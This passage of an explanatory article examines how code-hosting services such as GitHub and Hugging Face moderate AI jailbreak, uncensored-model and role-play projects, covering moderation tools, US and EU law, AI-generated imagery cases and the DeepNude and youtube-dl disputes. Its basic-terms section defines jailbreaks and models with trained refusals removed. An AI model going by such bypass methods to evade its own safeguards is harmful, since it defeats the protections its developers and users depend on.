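# How code-hosting services moderate AI jailbreak and role-play projects

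## What these services host and what their moderators can do

In late September 2026, a user of GitHub, the largest website for sharing software, published a project that lets people interact with small AI models while a signal pushes the models toward language about pain. *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes critics' demands that GitHub remove the project. *Someone 'Torturing' LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a 29 September post that asked people to "mass report" it.

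GitHub is a hosting service, meaning a company or association that stores other people's code, models or files and makes them available. It opened in 2008 and has over 100 million users, according to *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024). Hugging Face hosts AI models and had more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024). Civitai, which went online in late 2022, specialises in models that generate images. All three publish acceptable-use rules, the part of a service's terms that lists prohibited content and conduct. They also carry out takedowns, which make a repository, model or account unavailable, on their own initiative or at someone's request.

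### Basic terms

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Suppose a hobbyist writes a text adventure in which a language model plays a lighthouse keeper. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The repository might contain the game's code, a page describing the keeper's temper and past, and a few sample conversations. It would probably also contain a README, a text file that explains what the repository is for. Another user who wants the game in Portuguese can make a fork, a separate copy of the repository, and translate that copy without changing the original.

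The lighthouse game is a role-play project. The term covers software, prompts (the written instructions a model receives) and character descriptions that make a language model play a character or continue a story.

The game needs a model to run on, and a model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that are set in training and used to compute each answer. People who download the weights can run the model on a private machine, where its developer can't see what they do with it. Many people do so for mundane reasons. Gorwa and Veale found that one of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023 was a speech-recognition model that a Brazilian doctoral student had adapted from one of Facebook's.

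Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input meant to make it fulfil them. If a company trains a homework tutor never to give the finished answer, a pupil's message that gets the answer anyway is a jailbreak. A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged. An uncensored model, by contrast, has had its trained refusals weakened or removed, so it might write the murder scene in a detective novel that the original declined to write. "Abliterated" models are one kind. GitHub hosts software that automates this kind of modification, and WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that one such program has become more popular there.

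Developers can also alter a model while it runs. Salvaggio recalls a 2024 demonstration in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic amplified the internal activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude, and the model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the bridge. The project that critics reported in September borrowed from a similar experiment that used pain in place of the bridge.

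### Outputs, instructions and weights

For a moderator, the material in these repositories falls into three groups, and they differ in how much one can learn by looking.

Stored outputs, such as stories, pictures and conversation logs, are finished, so a moderator can read or view them and check them against the rules, much as on a social network.

Instructions and software include prompts, character files and chat programs. A moderator can read these, but the output depends on the model that receives them and on what the user types next. A character file for a cruel jailer is both fiction and input to a model. The chat program that runs it may contain nothing cruel, and would run a file for a lighthouse keeper just as well.

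Model weights are the hardest to inspect. The file is a long list of numbers, and a moderator can learn almost nothing about what the model will write by reading it. Someone has to run the model on different inputs and judge the results, and no one can try every input. In practice, moderators rely on the model card, a page that describes the model much as a README describes a repository.

One project can contain fictional output, tools that generate it, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and complaints often fail to distinguish them. A story about torture is fictional output. A chat program that could produce such a story is a general tool, while a program built to produce nothing else is a specialised one. NCII is a sexual image of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent, and it harms somebody outside the fiction. These may need different moderation responses.

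### A model as content and as a tool

Gorwa and Veale, who study the governance of online platforms, argue that AI models are unusually hard to moderate because they both hold content and act as open-ended tools.

The claim that a model holds content rests on two effects. First, models memorise some of their training data. Researchers test for this by giving a model a phrase from that data and checking whether it continues with the words that followed. GPT-J, a freely available language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data by this test. Second, models can rebuild ideas without repeating any wording, such as by assembling a biography from facts scattered over many sources or imitating an artist's style in a new picture. Gorwa and Veale compare easily retrievable memorised material to a compressed file, because storing a file that everyone knows how to unpack amounts to storing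 its contents. They find the case of rebuilt material much less clear, and a host may not discover such material until people are already using the model.

A model is a tool that people can use in ways its maker never planned. Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds on which a host could judge it. Moderators could look at the intended use, as presented in the title, description or model card. They could wait for evidence of actual misuse before acting. Or they could estimate the likely uses from what the model can do. These grounds correspond roughly to the legal ideas of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of intent or knowledge).

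Intended use is the easiest ground for moderators to apply, because the evidence is on the project's own page, but it is also the easiest to evade, because an uploader can write a bland description. Many projects also have no description. Tucker and colleagues estimate that about 56% of GitHub's public repositories, excluding forks, had a README in July 2024. Acting on actual misuse requires someone to monitor what happens outside the host, and moderators can act only after the harm has occurred. Judging by capability requires technical testing and, if moderators apply it strictly, rules out almost every general-purpose model, since most of them can write something vile.

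Rules written for posts don't specify whether software should be judged by its intended, actual or possible use, because posts don't raise that question. GitHub's 2019 community guidelines said "Don't post content that is pornographic." This rule suited photographs better than DeepNude, a program released that year that produced fake nude images from pictures of clothed women, because a repository could hold the program without containing any nude images. GitHub disabled copies of DeepNude, but Gorwa and Veale conclude that the policy did not clearly distinguish between content, content inside a model, and the potential to generate content. By August 2023, GitHub prohibited content "associated with sexual exploitation or abuse". That phrase is broad enough to cover a model, but it still doesn't specify which kind of use counts.

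The argument is weaker for role-play software that comes without weights. A chat program has no training data to memorise, so only the question about tools remains. According to Tucker and colleagues, GitHub generally approaches that question by asking whether code is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, or whether its author designed it solely for abuse.

### GitHub's moderation tools

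Much of what outsiders know about the controls available to GitHub's moderators comes from GitHub itself. When Tucker, Coogan and Pace published their article in September 2024, Tucker was a policy manager at GitHub, Coogan its online safety counsel and Pace its director of trust and safety. They acknowledge that they drew on their experience as employees. Their article is a good source on which tools existed in 2024 but a weaker one on whether their colleagues used them wisely, and it gives no figures for how often staff used each tool.

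GitHub partly automates spam flagging but relies on human reviewers for most other violations. The reviewers' main tools apply to the user's account. Flagging an account hides everything the user has posted but lets them keep working; staff typically flag spammers and disruptive people. Suspending an account stops the user from logging in, but their content can stay visible if it is useful to others. When critics call for a "ban" over a disputed project, a suspension may therefore leave that project online, while a flag would also hide the user's harmless projects.

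A second set of tools acts on the repository.

| Measure | Effect on visitors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Disable | Nobody can use the repository | Limit visibility |
| Geoblock | People in particular countries cannot reach it | Limit visibility |
| Restrict to collaborators | Only people working on the project can see it | Limit visibility |
| Exclude from promotion | It does not appear on GitHub's "explore" pages | Add friction |
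| Require login | Visitors need a GitHub account | Add friction |
| Banner | Visitors see a notice, which they can dismiss | Add friction |
| Warning page | Visitors must log in and click through | Add friction |
| Limit interaction | Only existing users, past contributors or collaborators can take part | Slow a sudden conflict |

Tucker and colleagues connect the visibility measures with content that is illegal in some countries or that people may use maliciously. Geoblocking is the narrowest of these measures. When a government shows that a project is illegal on its territory, GitHub tries to block the project only there. The friction measures suit projects with explicit content or misinformation, so they are the obvious candidates for a disturbing but lawful role-play project. Interaction limits protect a project's maintainers. Staff rarely apply them, and do so at a maintainer's request,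 for example during a harassment campaign.

Some outside evidence suggests that GitHub uses the milder measures. Gorwa and Veale found archived pages indicating that in 2018 GitHub began requiring users to log in to view faceswap, a popular program for swapping faces in videos, and dropped the requirement in 2019. GitHub seems to have announced neither change. When such measures go unannounced, outsiders can't easily tell how often hosts use them or against whom.

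In 2024, GitHub staff could not place a warning page on a site published through GitHub Pages, a companion service that turns the files in a repository into a website. They could only ask the owner to add one.

### Why removal takes the whole repository

GitHub's moderators cannot edit files, delete lines of code, or hide individual files within a project. Tucker and colleagues give an ethical and a practical reason for the ban on editing. Changing a user's code would mean claiming a kind of ownership that GitHub does not have, and it could break a project that other developers are using.

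Suppose the lighthouse game grows to forty characters and one of them is a sexualised portrait of a real neighbour. Moderators cannot remove only that character. They can ask the owner to do it, or they can apply one of the measures in the table to the entire game. Tucker and colleagues call disabling an all-or-nothing decision that staff should avoid unless it is necessary. GitHub has made the request to the owner a formal step for copyright complaints. If a complaint concerns only some files, the owner gets a chance to change them before staff disable the repository. Staff do not automatically disable forks along with the original, but first confirm that a fork contains the same material.

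The caution about disabling also comes from the way developers build software. A program usually relies on packages that other people have written, and a developer's tools may fetch them from a host each time they build the program. If the host disables one package, the build can fail for every program that needs it, and then for the programs that need those. A survey cited by Tucker and colleagues found open-source code, which anyone may use and change under its licence, in 96% of 1,067 commercial codebases. They describe the chain of failures in general terms and do not cite a specific outage caused by a GitHub takedown.

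The closest case is xz, a compression library that many versions of the Linux operating system include. On 29 March 2024 an engineer, Andres Freund, discovered that somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent years winning the trust of the library's maintainer, Lasse Collin, and then inserted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. GitHub blocked both Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts and disabled the content. That kept unsuspecting users from downloading the backdoor, but it also hindered security researchers trying to study it. GitHub soon unblocked Collin, who had played no part in the attack, and let him decide when to restore the original code.

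How much this applies to an AI project depends on who builds on it. A folder of character descriptions probably has no software depending on it, so disabling it would mainly inconvenience its readers. But taking down a popular chat program, or a model that other developers' applications load directly from the host, can harm the wrong people. An application that has to download the files again stops working, while anyone who already saved a copy keeps it, whatever they use it for.

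### Additional controls on model hosts

Services that run models as well as store them have more features they can disable. Hugging Face can let visitors try a model on its page or quickly start it on rented computers. It can disable either feature and leave the weights available for download. Gorwa and Veale expect this to deter little beyond casual misuse, since a determined user can run the weights elsewhere.

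Hugging Face also lets uploaders gate a model, so that anyone who wants the files must first accept its licence and give contact details. For some models, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, it has admitted only people on an approved list. The ordinary gate is weak because nobody checks the contact details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that one might call it "friction theatre". In 2022, Hugging Face's staff considered letting researchers keep access to a model trained on hateful forum posts, but could find no gate or licence that would guarantee people used it only for research.

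### How GitHub earns its money

GitHub hosts public projects for free and sells private repositories, extra features and computing. It charges by the user or by the amount of computing, whatever the content. Social networks funded by advertising, by contrast, profit from attention, and feeds that rank posts by engagement often amplify divisive ones. Tucker and colleagues compare GitHub to a broadband supplier or web host. They add that projects have little capacity to "go viral" on GitHub itself and that controversies usually spread on general social networks, as the September dispute did on X.

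On this account, GitHub gains little by promoting a shocking project. It also avoids pressure from advertisers to remove one. Gorwa and Veale name advertisers' sensibilities, legal threats and political scrutiny among the main forces that have changed moderation elsewhere. But a company without advertising may still care about content. A free public repository brings in no subscription revenue, and paying businesses might not want their supplier associated with it in the news. Tucker and colleagues, who as GitHub employees had little reason to raise that possibility, do not discuss it.

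For smaller hosts, computing can be mainly an expense. SourceHut decided in August 2026 to restrict generative AI. In *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, DeVault (2026) complains that "vibe coded" projects, whose authors leave most of the programming to a language model, use excessive resources and can cause outages, but says the deciding reasons were political and ethical. Codeberg belongs to an association whose members vote on its policies. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that members voted 358 to 144 in July to prohibit vibe-coded projects. Such a rule could exclude the lighthouse game because of how its author wrote the code, no matter how gentle the keeper is.

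## Free expression and the law on removing code and fiction

SourceHut and Codeberg did not need a court's permission to restrict AI-written projects, and neither would a host in the United States. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private hosts, though critics often call takedowns a violation of free speech. In Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private body does not take on the government's duties merely by hosting other people's speech.

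The First Amendment applies when government officials cause the removal. A state that outlawed cruel role-play software would have to defend that law in court. The Supreme Court held in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024) that officials may not coerce a company into suppressing views they dislike. The amendment does not bind foreign governments, so it would not limit their requests, such as those over AI models of Xi Jinping's voice.

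### Section 230

Private lawsuits are a separate risk, which Congress reduced in 1996 with Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. One provision protects hosts that leave material up by barring courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a character file in the lighthouse game defames a real neighbour, the neighbour can sue the file's author, but a defamation suit against the host will normally fail.

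Another provision protects hosts that voluntarily and in good faith restrict material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Congress therefore expressly allowed hosts to remove lawful material, such as disturbing fiction.

The protection does not apply to federal criminal law, including the chapters on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, to communications-privacy law, or to some sex-trafficking claims. It also does not apply to intellectual property law, so copyright complaints follow their own procedure. States can enforce their own laws only where these are consistent with the protection.

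Services that run models face a further legal uncertainty. The 1996 statute protects hosts from liability for other people's information, but it counts anyone who helped create or develop information as one of its providers. Weights that a user uploads to Hugging Face are plainly the user's. When Hugging Face runs those weights on its own page, however, its computers produce the answers to visitors' prompts, and the statute does not settle whether the company has helped create them. Disabling the demonstration while leaving the download available would reduce that legal risk as well as casual misuse.

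On 10 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, object that the law's main value was that it ended bad cases as early as possible. They are committed defenders of the statute, but their objection is sound, because a host that eventually wins may still have to pay for a longer case. A small host could find it cheaper to remove a project whenever somebody threatens to sue.

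### Moderation as the host's own expression

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 restricting how large platforms remove and rank posts, and trade associations challenged both. The appeals courts disagreed about whether moderation is speech. According to the American Action Forum's *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Eleventh Circuit saw a removal as a judgement based on the platform's own views of what is worth spreading, while the Fifth Circuit held that moderation is not speech.

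The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in Moody v. NetChoice in July 2024 because neither appeals court had examined the laws' full range of applications, as the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains. The associations had argued that the laws were unconstitutional on their face, and a court deciding such a claim must compare a law's unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones.

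Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless gave the lower courts guidance. Kagan wrote, in a passage that National Review quotes, that the First Amendment can protect "compiling and curating others' speech". Under that reasoning, a platform that keeps some posts out of its main feed is making an expressive choice, much as a newspaper editor does, and Texas could not override that choice to get a different balance of views.

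The ruling left a lot undecided. AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* lists direct messaging, online marketplaces and payment applications among the services the lower courts still had to consider. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards. According to the ABA Journal's *States can't regulate social media platforms to achieve 'speech nirvana'*, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, dismissed everything beyond the order to reconsider as "nonbinding dicta", remarks that later courts need not follow. Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas*, welcomed the majority's reasoning but expected a final resolution to take years.

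Kagan's reasoning applies only partly to code hosts. GitHub's "explore" pages resemble a curated feed, and leaving a project out of them is close to the editorial choice she described. But fetching a package from a known address with a build tool involves no selection or arrangement, and a private repository is closer to rented storage. A law that forced GitHub to promote a role-play project would probably face a stronger constitutional objection than one that forced it to keep storing the project.

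### Code as speech

Programmers have their own free-expression claim, which they usually shorten to "code is speech". In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and required an export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. Three years later a Ninth Circuit panel held in Bernstein v. United States that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing.

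The Ninth Circuit panel relied on the way cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and it declined to hold that all software is expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed its export rules and the larger panel never ruled on the question.

Later courts accepted that code can be speech but also considered what it does when it runs. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it conveyed. A person who reads a recipe must still decide to cook, but a computer carries out a program's instructions almost as soon as somebody clicks. A rule aimed at what code does faces a less strict test than one that censors ideas. It must serve a substantial government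 interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

Under this approach, some parts of a role-play project have more protection than others. A description of a cruel jailer is prose, and a law against it would target its ideas. Software that removes a model's trained refusals may teach an engineer something, but it also performs a task, so a legislature would have more room to regulate it. Weights are the hardest case because nobody reads them to learn an idea, and neither Bernstein nor Corley dealt with anything like them.

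Minnesota's 2026 law against "nudify" applications, which turn ordinary pictures of people into fake nudes, tests how far a state can go in restricting a tool. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on First Amendment grounds three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months, so he did not settle the constitutional question. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in a post in Techdirt's *amy klobuchar* collection, criticise the law for covering even consensual uses.

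### Obscenity and invented children

American free-speech law has no general exception for disturbing fiction. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling violent video games to minors and held that only sexual material can be obscene. A government therefore can't treat a torture scene without sexual content as obscene.

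Courts decide whether sexual material is obscene using the test from Miller v. California (1973), which *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) restates. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex. It must depict or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. And as a whole it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The words "as a whole" are hard to apply to interactive fiction, since the work might be one conversation, the character file behind it, or everything the game can generate.

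A stricter rule applies to sexual images of real children. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court held that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has no First Amendment protection even if it is not obscene, because it records the abuse of a child and circulating it harms the child further. In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appear to show a minor. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Court struck down that extension because the images involved no real child and the ban did not require them to be obscene.

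Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers obscene visual depictions of minors, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor exists. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images, reasoning that obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional.

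### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated CSAM. Investigators connected the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to the government, Anderegg had installed the image model Stable Diffusion on a laptop, added components that let it depict genitalia, and generated hundreds of realistic images of children. The government concedes that none of the images shows an actual child.

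Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor and possessing them. A district judge dismissed only the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed that decision.

Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints the court's reasoning, which starts from Stanley v. Georgia (1969). The Supreme Court held in Stanley that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The government argued that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that Stanley covered only images of adults. The judges responded that the film reels in Stanley had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the ruling depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

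The Supreme Court had made an exception to Stanley for images of real children in Osborne v. Ohio (1990), and the government wanted to extend it to generated ones. It argued that offenders could use the images to groom children, that the images could normalise abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that investigators increasingly cannot tell real images from generated ones. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. It had left open the possibility that stronger proof of a link between virtual images and abuse could change the result, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had mostly repeated its earlier arguments. The judges also looked at some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive.

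Technology has strengthened the last argument most. Lee, who wrote the opinion, expressed concern about the lines drawn in the older cases but added that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves." In a separate concurrence, Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026) made a similar appeal in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. As of early December 2026, the August decision was the latest known ruling in the case, and the other three charges remained.

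| Material | Can the government punish distribution? | Can it punish possession at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of a real child | Yes | Yes |
| Obscene images of an invented child | Yes | Not on the facts of Anderegg, in the Seventh Circuit |
| Images of an invented child that are not obscene | No, under Ashcroft | No, under Ashcroft |
| Obscene written fiction | Yes | No, under Stanley |

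Anderegg gives hosting services very little protection because it concerns what a person keeps at home, whereas a public repository distributes its contents. Section 230 does not block federal criminal law, so a host that knowingly distributes obscene images of invented children can't rely on that statute or on Anderegg. The charges concern images, not software, so the case does not decide whether someone may publish a model capable of making them.

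### Written fiction and real people

Section 1466A applies only to visual depictions, so written stories fall under the general obscenity laws. The Supreme Court confirmed in Kaplan v. California (1973), a case about a book without pictures, that text alone can be obscene. But serious literary value is easier to argue for a story than for an image, and a story can be written without a child present. A moderator who applies the same label to a prose role-play and a photorealistic image groups two things that American law treats differently.

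The legal analysis changes when a real person is involved. A story that presents invented crimes as fact may defame its subject, and a message that describes violence against its recipient may be a threat. In Ashcroft, the Court treated "morphed" pictures, which alter innocent photographs of real children, separately because they affect those children's interests. The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* describes a 2026 trial over obscene images. The defendant had used an AI website to depict real female celebrities as abused minors, though nobody had photographed such abuse.

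### The Take It Down Act

In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires many hosts to remove non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of identifiable people, including AI-made forgeries, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also remove known identical copies within that time. These duties took effect on 19 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces them, and Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* gives the possible civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

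Whether the Take It Down Act covers code hosts depends on its definition of a covered platform. National Law Review summarises this as a platform that serves the public and either primarily provides a forum for user-generated content or regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The examples of user content include messages, images and games, but not code. Mondaq's *Take It Down Act Signed Into Law* lists internet providers, email services and sites with mainly curated content among the exclusions, and ordinary code hosting resembles none of these.

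Civitai fits the definition fairly easily because its users post images as well as models. GitHub may also be covered, since users create nearly everything in its public repositories and discuss it there, but it could argue that it primarily provides tools for building software and that the forum is secondary. The FTC describes the Act's scope as broad, so a cautious code host would probably accept requests without waiting for a court to decide.

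The duty applies to images, not to programs that could make them. But it can affect a whole project on GitHub, where moderators cannot remove a single file. If somebody reports one image and the repository's owner does not respond, staff may have to disable the whole repository to meet the deadline. They would also have to look for known identical copies, including any in forks. The Act favours quick removal over careful review because it protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material later proves lawful, and has no counter-notice procedure like the one in copyright law.

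### The European Union's Digital Services Act

European law places more duties on the host. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It lets hosts prohibit lawful material but regulates how they do so. For example, a host could disable the lighthouse game for breaking a rule against cruel content, but it would have to follow the DSA's process.

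Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a host's terms to explain its restrictions and moderation methods in clear, plain language. The host must enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. This is the main contrast with the United States, where a private host has no comparable duty under the Constitution. "Due regard" requires the host to weigh users' rights against other interests, but it does not guarantee that a project stays online.

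Anyone who believes the game is illegal can send a notice under Article 16. That procedure does not cover complaints that the game is merely distasteful or breaks the host's terms, but a host may also choose to accept those.

When a host restricts content, Article 17 requires it to give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal ground or rule, and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty also covers milder measures that reduce visibility. In 2018, GitHub seems to have placed an unannounced login requirement on faceswap. A host that did the same today under its content rules would probably have to explain it.

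The game's author can then complain under Article 20, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the review, and the host may not leave it entirely to automation. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the host must reverse it without undue delay. People who reported a project can use the same system if the host rejected their notice. GitHub has its own appeals process, and Article 20 sets minimum requirements for such processes in the EU.

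A platform with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets is generally exempt from Article 20, the related rules on outside dispute settlement, and yearly transparency reports. It must still comply with Articles 14, 16 and 17. A small association that hosts code must therefore explain its decision but may not have to hear an appeal.

### The case for leaving lawful fiction tools up

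The best argument for restraint is the size of the largest hosts. Many developers rely on GitHub to find and share code, and when it disables a project, the author can lose contributors, discussions, and the address from which other programs fetch the code. No legislature in the United States could ban a violent story just because people found it disgusting, but one company can make the software for such stories much harder to find.

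Vague rules may also discourage people who never face a takedown. Safety researchers collect jailbreaks to test whether models resist them, and their collections look much like those of people who want to exploit the same weaknesses. Novelists and game designers have ordinary reasons to want a convincing villain. The careful ones in these groups may publish nothing if a mistake could make them lose an account that also holds unrelated work.

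The library comparison has limits. Copying a Git repository normally includes its full history, so an author can quickly move a small project to another host. Large models are harder to move because they cost more to store and distribute. The chilling effect is plausible but hard to measure, because the evidence would be projects that nobody published.

Legality is also a poor test of what a host should remove. Much spam is lawful, and when DeepNude appeared in 2019, no federal criminal statute specifically covered fake nudes of adults. A host that removed only illegal material might have kept DeepNude.

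### The case for letting hosts refuse

A duty to host would make people fund and put their name to work they reject, an objection that is strongest for a member-run association such as Codeberg. Hosts also have to consider the staff who review disturbing material and the users who share the service with it. Hosts may notice a harmful use years before a legislature acts. If hosts are free to set different rules, authors and users can choose among them, which is a benefit as long as moving between hosts stays easy.

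The argument from association weakens as a host grows and presents itself as a place for everyone's code. Tucker and colleagues compared GitHub to a broadband supplier or web host, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to editorial expression. Concern for staff justifies care with stored images and logs, but reading a chat program's code exposes a reviewer to very little disturbing material. Safety is a good reason to remove a tool built to make NCII, because its victims are identifiable. To remove a tool that writes fictional cruelty on the same ground, a host would need some evidence that the fiction leads to real-world harm and that a takedown would reduce that harm when copies remain elsewhere.

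None of this shows that a host should have to carry every lawful project. The concentration of power is a better argument for duties like those in Articles 14 and 17, which let the host choose its rules but require it to state them clearly and explain how a project broke them.

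## Rules made for ordinary code, 2015 to 2021

In July 2015, GitHub removed a program for converting videos because of an offensive word, and did not explain the removal at first. A fork kept by a user called Nixx went offline with the original. Adland, a site about advertising, published Nixx's account while the dispute was still running. A friend told Nixx about the removal on Saturday 25 July. GitHub had sent no email, and Nixx could no longer open the fork's settings, even to leave a link to a new address.

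On Sunday, GitHub replied that the original had broken the terms of service, but did not say how. Staff did not name the word, "retard", until Tuesday evening, when they restored the fork for 24 hours so that Nixx could remove the word. They cited a clause that let GitHub remove anything it judged, "in our sole discretion", to be offensive, obscene or "otherwise objectionable". The last phrase also appears in Section 230, where it suits the aim of giving hosts wide discretion, but in the terms of service it doesn't tell programmers which words to avoid.

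Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* points out that the word can also be a harmless verb meaning "delay". That defence is weak here, because a reader who knew the program replied that its authors had not meant the word innocently, and another noted that it was part of the program's original name. The complaint about uneven enforcement is stronger. Adland counted 224,477 results for the word in code on GitHub, and Techdirt reports that searches for offensive words turned up dozens of other possible violations that GitHub seemed to have left alone. Neither account identifies who complained about the program, and staff may have acted on one report without looking further.

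Nixx replaced the word with "git", which is both a British insult and the name of the software GitHub is built on. GitHub let the edited fork stay and restored the other copies.

The forks were the larger problem, because one decision about the original had cut off people who ran their own versions. This had happened before, in 2013, when GitHub took down a parody programming language after criticism on Twitter. Slashdot's *GitHub Takes Down Satirical 'C Plus Equality' Language* describes the takedown, and a reader there complained that the forks had disappeared too. GitHub later began checking each fork in copyright cases, which avoids this mistake.

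Word searches would work even worse for fiction. One Techdirt reader kept the master files of old Project Gutenberg books on GitHub. Some of these books contain language that offends people today, and the reader said that filtering it out would falsify history. A role-play project with a bigoted villain would raise the same problem.

### Face-swapping and DeepNude

The files in faceswap and DeepNude contained little that would offend a reader. People used faceswap for jokes and political satire, but it also raised fears of disinformation and fake pornography. Its README stated that the program "is not for creating inappropriate content". Gorwa and Veale say the contributors clearly understood that people would misuse it, and that some opened anonymous second accounts to work on it. This is unusual on GitHub, where programmers normally want credit for a popular project. By autumn 2023, more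 than 45,000 users had marked faceswap as a favourite.

GitHub kept faceswap online, and its only restriction seems to have been requiring visitors to log in from 2018 to 2019. Outsiders can't tell which rule GitHub applied or why it later dropped the requirement. A login requirement keeps out casual visitors, but anyone can open a free account.

DeepNude got a harsher response. The program appeared in June 2019 and worked only on pictures of women. Its creator withdrew it within days after a public backlash, but other people already had copies. The Register (2019) found links and instructions on YouTube and sellers on the chat service Discord. Some programmers had fixed bugs and removed the watermark that labelled each picture as fake. Others rebuilt the underlying model and posted it on GitHub without the original's simple interface.

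GitHub disabled these projects after users reported them. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company does "not proactively monitor user-generated content" but investigates reports, and that the code had broken its acceptable-use rules. According to The Verge, one uploader objected to attempts to "censor knowledge" and mocked the concern that the program could harm women. The objection carries less weight because people could study the underlying method without a version made for undressing women. DeepNude's model adapted pix2pix, a published technique from the University of California, Berkeley, for turning one kind of picture into another.

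The takedown had a limited effect. The Daily Dot's *GitHub bans DeepNude apps* reported that copies continued to spread elsewhere.

### Why the obscenity rule fitted badly

GitHub's 2019 guideline against pornographic content mentioned code only to reassure programmers that it did not prohibit "all code and content related to sexuality". It allowed sexual material that was part of a project or had an educational or artistic purpose, but did not explain when code would break the rule.

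The spokesperson said that GitHub did not condone "posting sexually obscene content". But DeepNude produced a picture only when someone ran it on a photograph, so to remove the program under this rule, staff had to treat a tool for making obscene images as obscene content.

That reading would also have covered faceswap if GitHub had applied it consistently, because people could use faceswap to make pornography. GitHub may have distinguished general tools from those designed for a single abusive purpose, which would have been sensible, but the guideline did not make that distinction.

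The guideline also did not mention consent. An obscenity rule is about how explicit a picture is, but the women in DeepNude's pictures were harmed because they had not agreed to them. A nude that an adult model commissioned and a fake nude of a colleague may be equally explicit. GitHub's current rule lists non-consensual intimate imagery separately and includes computer-generated images and text among the sexual depictions it may remove. This addresses consent, but the list still covers finished material and not the programs that produce it.

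Better wording would not have been enough. Gorwa and Veale found several DeepNude copies on GitHub in autumn 2023. A host that waits for reports will miss projects that nobody reports, but these were easy to find because GitHub listed them on a page for the topic "deepnude".

### youtube-dl

In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a free program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. The demand relied on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the main US law on online copyright.

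Most DMCA complaints allege that somebody has copied protected material. Section 1201 instead prohibits publicly offering technology designed to get around a "technological protection measure", such as the encryption on a film. The RIAA therefore objected to what youtube-dl did, not to copied code in it. The association also claimed that the program's documentation invited people to pirate popular songs, according to Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl*.

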